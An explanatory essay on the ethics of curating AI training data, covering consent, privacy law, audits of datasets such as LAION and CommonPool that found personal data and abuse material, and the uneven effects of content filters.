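# Ethics of curating AI training data: consent, provenance and documented harm

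## What does responsible curation ask for beyond obeying the law?

Training data is the text, images, sound or records that an AI model learns from. Curation is the work of choosing, collecting, filtering, labelling, documenting, releasing and maintaining that data. Many of the largest collections come from the open web. Their curators use automated programs to copy photographs, posts and documents from websites (web scraping), usually without asking the people who made the material or appear in it. The ethics of curation deals with what curators, and anyone who later uses their datasets, owe to those people.

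The law answers only part of this question, and people who build datasets have little else to guide them. Orr and Crawford (2024) interviewed 18 creators of prominent datasets for *Building Better Datasets*, and the creators shared worries about privacy, copyright and consent. One said that "there's no real guidelines" for handling such problems, and creators improvise.

### How a dataset comes together

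Scholars divide dataset development into stages in different ways. Khan and Hanna (2022), in *The Subjects and Stages of AI Dataset Development*, identified who may be harmed at each stage. DataComp CommonPool, a research dataset of 12.8 billion images with accompanying text, is a useful example. It was released in April 2023. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, traced how its curators built it and who has a stake in it.

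Suppose a woman called Marta photographs her father's seventieth birthday. The picture shows him in his wheelchair next to Marta's six-year-old son. She posts it on a photo-sharing site under a licence that allows reuse, with a caption that names them both, and the file contains the coordinates of the house, which her phone recorded. Marta took the picture and owns the copyright, so she is the rights holder. Her father and son are the data subjects, the people the data depicts or describes.

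Curation starts with collecting data. CommonPool's curators took snapshots of the web from 2014 to 2022 from the archive of Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation, extracted each image's address and attached text, and downloaded the images. This process would collect Marta's picture and its caption. She chose to publish the picture, but her father may not know it is online. The company that runs the site has its own concerns, such as the terms on which machines copy its pages and the cost of serving them.

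The curators then filter the data. CommonPool's team used software to discard sexual and toxic material, and ran a face detector so that users would receive the images with faces blurred. Marta may well want her picture left whole, while her father may want the opposite. Blurring would only partly satisfy him, because the wheelchair and the caption remain.

Some curators hire annotators to label their data, often through an outside vendor, while CommonPool's curators left this to software. Annotators who have to guess strangers' age, gender and ethnicity want decent pay and clear instructions. The people being labelled would prefer that no one guessed these traits, or at least that the guesses were right. Curators do not always know how the annotators fare. For *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 curators. One thought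 the pay on a project was fair but could not get the exact figures because they were confidential.

Documentation describes the finished dataset for people who might use it. CommonPool's documentation includes a warning that the data very probably contains sensitive material. This helps researchers who are choosing between datasets, but not Marta's family, whom nobody notifies.

CommonPool's curators released it on the sharing platform Hugging Face as a table of image addresses, captions and other details. Users run a script that downloads the pictures from the original websites and blurs the faces, but they can switch the blurring off. The table includes face locations to guide the blurring, and users could also use these to extract the faces.

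Reuse is the last step, and curators see the least of it. The dataset user may train a model and pass it to a deployer, the organisation that puts it into service. The deployer may then apply it to people whether or not they have any connection with the dataset. In fifteen years an employer could screen a job application from Marta's son with a model that learned from his childhood picture. CommonPool's curators meant it for academic research, but the licence on their table permits commercial use. Several curators told Zhao and colleagues that they could not track who used their data. They count citations instead, but these include papers that only discuss the idea behind a dataset.

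### Why a lawful dataset can still wrong someone

Copyright protects a work and belongs to whoever made the work or acquired the right. Data protection law protects people with regard to information about them, whoever recorded it. Marta's licence therefore covers the copyright in her photograph but does not affect her father's data protection rights. Conversely, if her father and son agreed to everything and Marta refused, a curator could satisfy both data subjects and still infringe her copyright.

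Some curators have treated a Creative Commons licence, a standard licence that lets authors permit reuse of their work, as if it meant that the people in the picture had consented. *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* (Andrews, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a "Creative Commons loophole". The best-known case is MegaFace, a face recognition dataset of photographs that people had shared openly. According to Open Future's *AI Commons report* (2023), its use did not seem to break the licence conditions, but it still became a standard example of privacy harm.

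Data protection law does not close the gap, because it varies by place. Hong and colleagues compared three regimes. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a recognisable photograph is personal data even if anyone can view it. California's privacy law excludes "publicly available" information, but the exclusion depends on how the information became public and through whom, which may matter for Marta's father, since he did not post the picture. Oregon has a similar exclusion but treats all data about children as sensitive, and Hong and colleagues conclude that a curator there would need consent to use it. Whether the law protects the picture also depends on who handles it. California's law covers only for-profit businesses, so a university team could probably compile a dataset without being subject to it, while a large company that trained on the same file would be.

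Universities have another safeguard in their research ethics boards, called institutional review boards in the United States. The federal rules for these boards, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), apply to research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates, so they generally don't cover a company that scrapes the web with its own money. Research under the rules involves a "human subject" only if the investigator interacts with a living person or uses identifiable private information. The rules also exempt secondary research, the reuse of existing information, when that information is publicly available.

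Andrews and colleagues trace this treatment to an assumption that existing public data carries minimal risk. The regulation defines minimal risk as harm or discomfort no greater than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations. Yet the exemption depends only on whether the data is publicly available, so nobody has to estimate what might happen to Marta's father. Researchers still rely on this reasoning. *How AI Experiences Art* (2026) says in its ethics statement that the study needed no board oversight because it used only publicly accessible archives and involved no contact with living people.

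The assumption is open to doubt. *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable* (Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues, 2026) recounts an argument by Jacob Metcalf and Kate Crawford that data science is often research about humans without counting as human-subjects research, so the exemption is based on an outdated picture of what researchers do. A study of staff at 59 US review boards found no consensus on which research into online social life needs review. Only 13.9% of 727 studies that used Reddit data mentioned ethics review, and most of those did so to record an exemption.

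Review would miss some wrongs even if it covered every scraped dataset. Under the federal rules, boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. Andrews and colleagues describe a case in which the data subjects had consented to the research. Researchers trained a model to distinguish Uyghur, Korean and Tibetan faces, and critics objected that it could help the surveillance of Uyghurs in China, most of whom had nothing to do with the study. In *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), SACHRP, a US government advisory committee, recommended a somewhat wider remit, with boards considering risks to people who are not research subjects when those risks are more than minimal. The committee also acknowledged that research on data that identifies no individual escapes review and can still harm groups.

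### Four principles from research on people

Andrews and colleagues at Sony AI applied the principles behind the protection of human research subjects to images of people. They wrote their recommendations for datasets used to test whether computer vision systems are fair and reliable. They concede that the recommendations may not scale to collections of billions of images, but the principles themselves are more general.

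Autonomy is respect for people's right to decide for themselves. A curator who follows this principle seeks informed consent, meaning agreement given freely and with understanding, from everyone whom an image shows or makes identifiable. Marta could not consent for her father. For her son, the curator would need a guardian's consent and the boy's own agreement, sought in language a six-year-old can follow. If the boy is unwilling, the curator leaves him out, even if Marta wants him included.

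Justice concerns the fair distribution of risks, costs and benefits. It affects who appears in a dataset and what contributors earn. Andrews and colleagues recommend that curators pay each contributor more than the minimum wage in that person's country, taking into account the difficulty of the task.

Beneficence means actively promoting people's well-being. When labeling images, for example, curators should ask the people pictured to describe themselves instead of having annotators infer their gender or ancestry. Inference can insult people, and it often fails. In one large image dataset, annotators could not assign an age group to 40.2% of the people.

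Non-maleficence, the duty to avoid harm, means removing identifying details of anyone who has not consented. Blurring faces is not enough, because software can recognise people from the rest of their bodies at better than chance rates. Andrews and colleagues would also redact bodies, clothing and accessories, and replace exact coordinates with a city and country. They would keep the copyright owner's name, but in a family photograph that name may identify the family, so the interests of the rights holder and the data subject conflict again.

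The principles can also conflict. A dataset that tests whether a system works for wheelchair users has to include them and record that they use wheelchairs, and a record of disability can hurt someone if it leaks. Andrews and colleagues suggest that curators collect such details only from volunteers and report them only in aggregate. This is safer for someone like Marta's father, but it presumably makes it harder to find which individual pictures a system gets wrong.

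### Writing down the purpose first

Andrews and colleagues want curators to write a purpose statement before collecting data, whereas most proposals for better practice ask them to describe a dataset once it exists. The statement covers why the curators want the data, what the dataset should contain, which uses they will permit and who they expect to use it.

Stating a dataset's purpose before collecting it limits what a curator has reason to collect. A team testing whether a driving system detects wheelchair users needs street scenes in varied light and weather, but not birthday parties, children's names or the coordinates of private houses. A curator who writes the purpose afterwards already has the data and can adjust the purpose to fit it. Andrews and colleagues warn that this can lead to hindsight bias, in which the outcome comes to look like the plan, and purpose creep, in which the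 data is gradually put to uses that its subjects never agreed to.

They also propose that reviewers examine the statement before collection, as in registered reports, where a journal accepts a study based on its plan. More than 300 journals offer this format. Early acceptance would give curators some assurance that the slower and more expensive route will lead to a publication.

This case rests on argument and analogy. Andrews and colleagues did not test whether datasets with a purpose statement turn out better, and a statement alone cannot stop someone who downloads the files from using them for another purpose. The makers of a general-purpose collection also cannot say much about its purpose. Andrews and colleagues count this against such collections, because without a defined task it is hard to decide what to include, how to label it or what consent to ask for. But developers want breadth.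 One curator told Zhao and colleagues that people probably wouldn't train on fair datasets unless the datasets were very large.

### Should curators leave the rest to legislators?

A curator could accept most of this and still argue that legislators should decide anything beyond the law. This is a strong argument, because nobody elected curators, and conscientious people in their position reach different conclusions. Pennekamp and colleagues describe three teams that searched the source files of the same archive of scientific papers for private information that authors had accidentally left in them. The teams disagreed on whether to release their search tools and on whether they could follow the links they found. Voluntary restraint also puts scrupulous curators at a disadvantage, since they pay for consent while their competitors scrape. A statute would bind all of them, and voters could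 change it if they disagreed with it.

Creative Commons took a similar view in 2019, when it responded with *Use and Fair Use* to complaints from Flickr users. They had learned that IBM had built a face recognition dataset with links to a million of their photographs. Ryan Merkley, then chief executive of Creative Commons, said copyright was a poor tool for protecting privacy and that such issues "rightly belong in the public policy space", according to the legal news site Above the Law. He added that good solutions would take account of community norms as well as law.

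One problem with waiting for legislators is that a dataset on the open web is subject to the laws of many jurisdictions, and those laws conflict. Another is that legislation can come too late. CommonPool's snapshots end in 2022, before many websites began to restrict scraping for AI, and Andrews and colleagues point out that later measures cannot undo harm already done. In the meantime, curators have to make the choices themselves. CommonPool's curators decided to blur faces by default, to let users turn the blurring off and to publish the captions. Ciston (2025), in a guide for people who work with datasets, observes that taking "no position" on the ethical questions is still taking a position.

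The more serious problem is that each party can say another is responsible. Hong and colleagues describe a person who found their own medical records in LAION-5B, an earlier dataset of five billion images with text, and wanted them taken down. One of the dataset's authors replied that the hosting website was responsible, because the curators "are not hosting any of these images". Open Future's *AI Commons* criticises the Creative Commons statement for similarly shifting responsibility to others and leaving the problem open. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) recommends that developers ask whether they are relying on someone earlier or later in the supply chain to have dealt with the ethics. For harms that escape formal review, SACHRP assigns responsibility to sponsors, institutions, investigators and journal editors, individually and together.

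The objection is right that good conduct has limits. One careful curator cannot make competitors pay for consent, and a copyright licence cannot replace a privacy law. The objection is much weaker for decisions the curator has to make anyway, such as whether to keep the caption with Marta's photograph or to collect pictures of children at all. Hong and colleagues address both policymakers and the people who build AI systems. They want the legal idea of "publicly available" information reworked so that it limits AI built on indiscriminate scraping, and they argue that cleaning methods such as face blurring need closer scrutiny.

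## What harm has been documented in training datasets?

Most evidence of harmful material in training data comes from audits, in which outside researchers download a public dataset and search it systematically. Auditors have found pornography, racial slurs used as labels, child abuse images, passports and medical details. They have shown much less about how this material affects the people concerned, partly because most examine only the dataset, not what happens after someone trains a model on it.

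### The first audits

ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled images, did much to start the current wave of AI research. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large Datasets*, audited its best-known part, about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. They used existing models to count the people, estimate their ages and genders, and score the images for nudity. One model detected 101,070 people in 83,436 images, none of whom had explicitly agreed to be included. Another detected 132,201 people in the training images alone, but produced more false positives.

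Researchers used the nudity scores to choose five categories, including "bikini" and "miniskirt", and searched them by hand. They confirmed 62 images that were pornographic, exposed someone's private parts or were voyeuristic, such as photographs taken up a woman's skirt. This is a minimum, since the search concentrated on those five categories.

Prabhu and Birhane also looked at the labels in Tiny Images, a set of about 79 million small pictures. Its curators took the labels from WordNet, a database that records English words, including racial slurs. Using those slurs as labels turned them into descriptions of the people pictured. ImageNet's labels also came from WordNet, and its own team had judged 1,593 of its 2,832 categories of people potentially offensive. *Automating Ambiguity* (Birhane, 2021) reports that the audit led to the withdrawal of Tiny Images.

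The next audit, *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021), examined a much larger dataset, LAION-400M, which pairs 413.9 million images from the web with their captions. The researchers first used the search page that the dataset's curators had published, where everyday words such as "Aunty" and "Nigerian" brought up pornography, including scenes of sexual violence. Since the search software might have skewed these results, they also searched the captions and web addresses directly. Of 34,516 entries containing "Desi", a word for people of South Asian origin, 34.1% also contained a term from a short list that included "porn" and "rape". The share was 28.2% for "Latina" and 16.4% for "Nun".

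These percentages are weaker evidence than they look because the word list also included "hot", which a plain text search will find in "photo". LAION's own filter rated 9,327 of the 11,782 suspect "Desi" entries as unlikely to be explicit. Birhane and colleagues took this as evidence that the filter was unreliable, but their word list could partly explain the low ratings. The results they saw on the search page establish that the material was in the dataset but give little indication of how common it was.

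The makers of Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen have disclosed training on parts of the dataset LAION-5B. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it contained child sexual abuse material, and its publisher, LAION, took it offline. In 2024 Human Rights Watch reported that it also contained photographs of identifiable children. Screening for illegal images would not have caught these photographs, because an ordinary photograph of a child is legal to possess.

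### How to audit a dataset too large to read

CommonPool contains 12.8 billion images, which would take about 400 years to view at one per second. Auditors therefore draw a random sample, use software to pick out likely cases, check those by hand and use the result to estimate the total.

Hong and colleagues worked with a random sample of 12.8 million images, one in every thousand. Their estimate of how many images show real people's résumés went as follows:

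1. Software read any text in the images and searched it for terms such as "resume", "curriculum vitae" and "cover letter". This gave 3,770 candidates, of which 3,634 downloaded successfully.
2. The researchers looked at these and discarded everything that was illegible, obviously fake or not a résumé or cover letter. That left 805.
3. They searched for each person online. They kept a résumé only if a public profile or news article had the same name and shared at least three other details with it, such as a job title, city or graduation year. That left 168.
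4. Since the sample was a thousandth of the dataset, they multiplied by 1,000, which gives 168,000 images.

Another random sample would have given a somewhat different count. For rare items, the count typically varies by about its square root, which here is about 13, or 13,000 after scaling up. A 95% confidence interval for a single estimate extends about twice that far in each direction, from roughly 143,000 to 193,000. Hong and colleagues were making several estimates, which made it more likely that at least one interval would miss the true value, so they widened the interval using a standard adjustment, the Bonferroni correction. Their published range is 136,000 to 200,000.

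This range accounts only for random sampling error. The search missed résumés without the search terms, and people with no public profile would have been excluded at the third step. Because of these omissions and their focus on English text, Hong and colleagues treat the estimate as a lower bound. However, it counts images rather than people, and 20 of the 168 résumés had copies on other image-hosting sites.

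They used a similar method to test CommonPool's face blurring. In 100,000 random images, they found 1,445 where Amazon's face detector detected a face and CommonPool's own detector did not. Checking these by hand, they found that 854 showed human faces, 357 showed drawings and 234 were false alarms. This implies that 100 to 119 million images in the whole dataset contain faces that the default blurring misses. Most of these faces are tiny, covering less than 400 square pixels, so the figure overstates how many people a stranger could recognise. However, 48 of the 854 images clearly showed a child under 13, which would correspond to about six million images in the full dataset.

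Detection software flagged 1.3 million names in the sample's captions, but Hong and colleagues found by manual inspection that many of its detections were false. They did confirm photographs of credit cards with their security codes, as well as passports, driving licences and US Social Security numbers. One image showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption. Another 142 entries gave someone's full name together with their race, religion or sexual orientation. Of these, 139 showed a face, but the default blurring would have covered faces in only 119.

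Image files can also expose personal information that isn't visible in the picture. Hong and colleagues examined 5,000 images whose files had a location tag. The tag gave exact coordinates in 28.6% of them, and about 6% of those files also contained a full name.

### Audits from 2026

More recent auditors have looked for particular kinds of private information. Lohanimit, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Image Datasets*, searched LAION-400M for pregnancy ultrasound scans. Expectant parents often post these to announce a pregnancy, and the scan may show the mother's name, the hospital and the date. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise them and ran it on the whole dataset. It picked out 1,364 images, of which 833 remained after the researchers removed duplicates with software and checked the rest by hand.

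The number of scans the classifier missed is hard to estimate. In tests it missed 4% of ultrasounds and wrongly accepted 1.4% of other images. At that second rate, it would have wrongly flagged more than five million of 400 million images, but it flagged only 1,364 in all. The researchers had deliberately made the test images difficult, and these were evidently unlike the web as a whole, so the 4% may not apply to the dataset either. The researchers also inspected the 1,872 images that the classifier had narrowly rejected in a sample of one million from LAION-400M, and found no scans. But at the rate the classifier was finding scans, a million images would contain only about three, so this check was unlikely to reveal much.

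Lohanimit and colleagues then searched the 833 images for private details using text-recognition software and Presidio, Microsoft's tool for detecting personal information. The software flagged at least one name, place, date or phone number in 191 images, and all four in 18. In 200 images that the researchers also read themselves, it found only 35% of the names, and 38% of the names it flagged were wrong, so the figure of 191 is rough. Some of the images also appear to be commercial photographs with models rather than pictures of private pregnancies, because "stock" was among the most common caption words in two groups totalling 175 images.

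A smaller dataset allows a much more exact count. RVL-CDIP, a standard test for software that classifies documents, is made up of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) draws on a review of the entire collection by a team of nine, who checked it by hand. Two people read each page in about half of the collection, and one expert read each remaining page. The team found sensitive personal information on 15,956 pages, or 4%, including 2,342 Social Security numbers, 12,800 dates of birth and 3,908 home addresses.

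Many of these pages are job applications and staff records from a time when American employers routinely used Social Security numbers to identify employees. Those employees could not have guessed that machine learning researchers would one day distribute their records. Researchers have built four other datasets from the same archive, and all four also contain Social Security numbers.

Because people had read every page, Larson and Leach could measure what software would have missed. They tested four commercial or open-source detectors on 1,773 of the documents. Presidio recognised 97% of the scanned forms that contained a Social Security number, while Microsoft's Azure service recognised 70%. The readers had recorded eleven kinds of information, ranging from home addresses to health, seven of which none of the four tools could detect. By contrast with Presidio's 97% on these forms, software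 built around it found 35% of names on ultrasounds, so an auditor has to measure a detector's errors on the material being audited.

These audits all cover datasets that outsiders can download. Companies often keep their training data secret, so outsiders usually learn what it contains only if the company reports it. Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (January 2026) reports that during 2025 Amazon found hundreds of thousands of items that it believed included child sexual abuse in data it had gathered to improve its models. Amazon removed the items before training and reported them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports.

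The centre received more than a million AI-related reports that year, most of them from Amazon, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material). None of Amazon's reports involved AI-generated material, as Techdirt's *Six Months Of 'AI CSAM Crisis' Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* points out. They concerned material Amazon had collected, though many people took the total as evidence of a flood of AI-generated abuse images. Amazon said only that the material came from external sources, which gave investigators little help in finding the victims or the perpetrators. The episode suggests that a large company's raw data can contain a great deal of abuse material, but the count is of suspected items and comes from Amazon itself.

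### From presence to injury

Reports of these findings tend to conflate several claims: that a dataset contains harmful material, that the material exposes a real person, that a model has memorised it and can reproduce it, and that someone has been injured as a result. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

People inspected individual items in ImageNet, CommonPool and RVL-CDIP and confirmed what they were, so there is no serious doubt that the material is present. The uncertainty is mostly about how much there is, and it is greatest for closed datasets, which outsiders cannot sample.

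The evidence that real people are exposed is also strong, at least for particular cases. Hong and colleagues matched each of their 168 résumés to somebody's public profile or press coverage. Prabhu and Birhane identified women in voyeuristic ImageNet photographs using reverse image search, which finds other copies of a picture or face online. Some of the women were teachers, doctors or professors. Prabhu and Birhane did not publish the number or location of these images, to avoid drawing attention to the victims, so other researchers cannot check the result.

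Personal details identify people more easily when combined. Lohanimit and colleagues cite a well-known estimate that gender, date of birth and postal code together can identify 87% of people in the United States. A staff record in RVL-CDIP may contain all three, along with a Social Security number.

Memorisation is a property of the model, so an audit of the dataset cannot establish it. A model has memorised an item if it can output an exact or near-exact copy, and getting it to do so is called extraction. Hong and colleagues describe how a researcher can enter a caption from the training data into an image generator such as Stable Diffusion and sometimes get an almost identical copy of the matching picture. In 2023 a team led by Nicholas Carlini recovered more than a thousand training images from several generators. Other researchers have since reconstructed training images without knowing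 the captions, by training the model further. Language models are vulnerable too, and researchers have extracted personal information from ChatGPT.

Models can leak personal data, but it is less clear how likely they are to reproduce any given image. A thousand images is a tiny share of these generators' training data, and neither Hong and colleagues nor Lohanimit and colleagues tested whether a model could reproduce the résumés and ultrasounds they found. Two of their observations are concerning, however. Of the 1,364 ultrasound images the classifier found, 531 were duplicates. Duplicates weaken differential privacy, a training method that adds noise to hide the influence of any one record, because it assumes that each person's data appears only once. Hong and colleagues also mention recent work suggesting that when curators remove some personal information, a model may memorise more of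 what remains.

The evidence that someone has been injured is the weakest, and much of it consists of allegations in lawsuits. In July 2026 new plaintiffs joined a class action against Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. Huo's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports that they say people used the companies' tools to make sexually explicit images of them as children. One plaintiff, a minor, alleges that her stepfather used Grok to produce more than 7,000 such images from a photograph of her at 11. SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai's Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs* (2026) adds that the plaintiffs' complaint is also about Stability AI's release of an early model trained on a dataset containing explicit material.

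If these allegations are true, the harm is grave, but its link to the dataset is indirect. By this account, the girl's photograph came from her stepfather, not from training data. The explicit material in the dataset would at most have helped a model learn to make such images, and the person who used the tool and the company that set its safeguards would share the blame. Another proposed class action alleges a more direct link, accusing xAI of training Grok on abusive images that Grok had generated, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*.

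The audits describe a risk of fraud or stalking from their most common findings, such as résumés, addresses and Social Security numbers, but they do not identify anyone who suffered either because this information was in a dataset.

### Is it an injury just to be in a dataset?

A sceptic could accept these numbers and still deny that they are evidence of harm. The résumés make up about 13 in every million CommonPool images. They were already on the open web, and the curators published only their URLs. During training, software adjusts a model's numerical settings, and nobody needs to look at the images. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on personal information will not necessarily leak it.

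*Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) studies storytelling in Dolma, a large dataset of web text. Its ethics statement says that the study needed no ethics review because the people who wrote the text "could not have an expectation of privacy".

Distributing a dataset that contains photographs of child abuse does harm even if nobody trains a model on it, because each time someone copies or views a photograph, they harm the child in it again. The same is true of voyeuristic photographs, though the harm is less severe.

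For other material, the best reply is that collecting information changes how exposed it is. Hong and colleagues draw on the legal idea of practical obscurity, the protection people have when information about them is technically public but scattered and hard to find. LAION's search tool removed much of that protection because anyone could type in a description and see matching images. LAION's curators had presented the tool as a way for people to find their own pictures and ask for their removal. The study of Dolma created a similar risk by labelling passages according to how personal and emotional they were. Its ethics statement warns that others could use the labels to find "sensitive personal disclosures". This warning is hard to reconcile with the claim that the writers had no privacy to lose.

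Copying also makes exposure last longer. Hong and colleagues traced a military document, which showed a Social Security number, to a social media account under the same person's name. The image in CommonPool came from a different hosting site, so deleting the original post would not have affected the copy.

Another reply is that people can be wronged without suffering any damage. Lohanimit and colleagues rely on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that using information in a way that breaks the norms of the setting where it was shared violates privacy, even if the information was never secret. They cite a survey of 117 pregnant women on Facebook, most of whom had shared their scans only with friends or family and so had not offered them to people building image generators.

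One woman's complaint about a dataset of Tinder photographs fits this account. In 2017, according to a TechCrunch report summarised in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), a developer scraped 40,000 pictures from the dating app to train a model to tell men from women. He posted them on the data science site Kaggle, and more than 300 people had downloaded them by the time of the report. The woman, whose pictures were in the set, told the reporter that she disliked the idea of people using them for "some sad 'researches'". She did not claim any damage, but her complaint makes sense without it, though one interview cannot show how most users felt. The argument is weaker for résumés posted publicly to attract employers, and Hong and colleagues accept that job seekers may expect strangers to see their work history. It still applies to some details they found in those résumés, such as the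 birth dates of applicants' children.

People may also have been harmed without anyone tracing the harm to a dataset. Companies often do not disclose their training data, and a victim of identity fraud has no obvious way to discover that the thief used a dataset. The lack of documented cases is therefore only weak evidence that harm is rare, and no evidence that it is common.

A curator does not need evidence that someone has been harmed before removing a Social Security number from a dataset. The risk may be small, but the number is of no use to someone building a document classifier. When Larson and Leach replaced the sensitive details on 445 résumés with invented ones, a classifier gave every résumé the same label as before. The decision is harder when the dataset's users want the personal material, for example to study how strangers write about their lives.

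## Can filtering remove the harm, and what harm can it cause?

Filtering can make harmful material much rarer in a dataset, but it cannot guarantee that none remains. Filters also discard harmless material, and some groups lose far more of it than others. Filtering relies on people to label the examples the software learns from and to check what it flags.

### How the main filters work

The simplest filter discards any document that contains a word on a blocklist. The curators of C4, a large collection of English web text, used the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that the list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. A blocklist takes little computing power to apply and anyone can read it, but it ignores context. This one includes "sex", so the filter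 discards sex education pages along with pornography.

A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled as harmful or harmless. It gives each new item a score, and the curator discards items that score above a chosen cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more harmful items but also discards more harmless ones. Classifiers also differ in what they flag as harmful. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran several on web text, and one flagged only 35.8% of what another flagged. They also tested "quality" filters, which keep text that resembles a trusted source. One that used Wikipedia as its trusted source kept about nine-tenths of the sentences that other filters had flagged as harmful.

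For child abuse images, curators can use fingerprints. Software reduces each image to a short code, called a hash, and compares it with the codes of images that investigators have already identified. Some hashes barely change when someone resizes a picture. This method rarely flags an innocent image, and the curator doesn't need copies of the illegal ones. However, it cannot recognise an image that no investigator has catalogued. David Thiel used hashes, among other techniques, to find the abuse images in LAION-5B. LAION's own classifier had missed some of them, as Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) note in *Who's in and who's out?*

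To hide faces, software first has to detect them. It then blurs them, covers them or paints artificial faces over them.

### Why a 99% accurate filter makes millions of mistakes

In a hypothetical example, a dataset has a billion items, and one in 10,000 is harmful. A detector catches 99% of the harmful items and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99,000 | 9,999,000 |
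| Kept | 1,000 | 989,901,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 999,900,000 |

Harmful items are now about a hundred times rarer, at roughly one in 990,000, but a thousand remain. If they are abuse images, everyone who shares the dataset also shares them.

Fewer than 1% of the flagged items are harmful, because the data contained far more harmless items than harmful ones. The curator can delete all ten million flagged items or pay people to check them. At ten seconds each, checking would take about 28,000 hours, or a year's work for around 15 people. A stricter cut-off would produce fewer false alarms but miss more harmful items.

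Deleting 1% of the harmless items would matter little if the losses fell evenly. In practice they do not.

### Who gets filtered out

C4's blocklist removed about 30 million of 395 million documents, and these contained about a fifth of the text. Dodge and colleagues sorted a random 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with subjects such as medicine, science, law and politics.

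The researchers then used a model trained on tweets to estimate which variety of English each document was written in. The blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The model infers dialect from words, including some on the blocklist, so it may overstate the gap. The blocklist was probably not the main reason these dialects were scarce, because African American English made up 0.07% of documents in the finished dataset and would have made up only about 0.11% without the blocklist.

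Dodge and colleagues found that a blocklist was more likely to remove documents that mentioned a sexual orientation than those that mentioned a race or ethnicity. In a small sample that they read, 22% of the removed documents mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. The researchers advise curators against using blocklists on web text.

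Filters that don't target offensive content can also exclude some groups more than others. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, can score how well a caption matches a picture, and curators use it to discard badly matched pairs. In a 2024 study, Hong and colleagues applied it to 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool and kept the best-matching 30%, as CommonPool's curators had done. Captions with words such as "gay" or "transgender" passed less often than captions with other identity words. Among pictures with a single face, those that software labelled male outnumbered those it labelled female by 42% before filtering and by 64% afterwards. The researchers call this "exclusion amplification", meaning that a group that starts with few pictures loses a larger share of them.

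The pattern had exceptions. By the study's rough measure of race, pictures of Black people passed the filter most often and pictures of Asian people least often. The researchers also caution that the captions may be part of the cause, since some websites describe their pictures better than others.

CLIP also favoured commercial work. Stock photographs and worksheets that teachers sell online passed at unusually high rates, so a filter meant to improve quality gave more weight to material whose owners expect payment. CLIP was also no substitute for a safety filter. In a sample of about 400,000 pairs, the researchers found 211 with sexually explicit text that CommonPool's earlier filter for such text had missed. At that rate, the full dataset would contain nearly seven million such pairs. CLIP let through 11 of the 211.

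Later studies of text have mostly found the same unevenness, though the size of the effect depends on the filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier counted mentions of named people in web pages. A blocklist of sexual words removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men, while the three classifiers removed less than 1% of mentions in every group. The most common occupation among the Western women removed was pornographic actor, so some of the gap reflects what the pages were about.

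In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four filters and three guardrails, which are models that screen a finished system's inputs and outputs. The sexual blocklist flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. These rates are high partly because the researchers looked only at sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so the rates do not show how much text about transgender people a filter would remove from the web.

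Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. One classifier flagged a description of how doctors examine warts. But the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters disagreed, and some of the students' judgements are debatable. For example, one student wanted to keep an advertisement for "call girls" because sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented.

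Quality filters may harm a group more than the removal of offensive language does. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a paper on a dataset of queer slang, compared how well a language model handled each term with the scores that Dolma's filters gave it. The model's performance was related to the quality scores but not to the toxicity scores. This is a correlation in one model, but it suggests that auditors should examine quality filters as closely as blocklists.

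The effect on the people left out is harder to measure. Dodge and colleagues expect models to work less well for them, for example in translation or search, but did not test this. Stranisci and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which similar filtering made models worse for the community concerned. Exclusion can also protect people. A woman who writes about her sexuality on a personal blog may be glad that a filter removed the blog, even if the resulting model works less well for people like her.

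### Why hiding a face may not hide the person

Blurring faces seems to have little effect on model performance. Hong and colleagues report in their 2025 audit that CommonPool's curators found that models trained on blurred and unblurred pictures performed similarly in their tests. However, models trained on the blurred pictures could still classify people's race and gender much better than chance. The blurring missed some faces, which may be one reason, but the models may also have used other clues.

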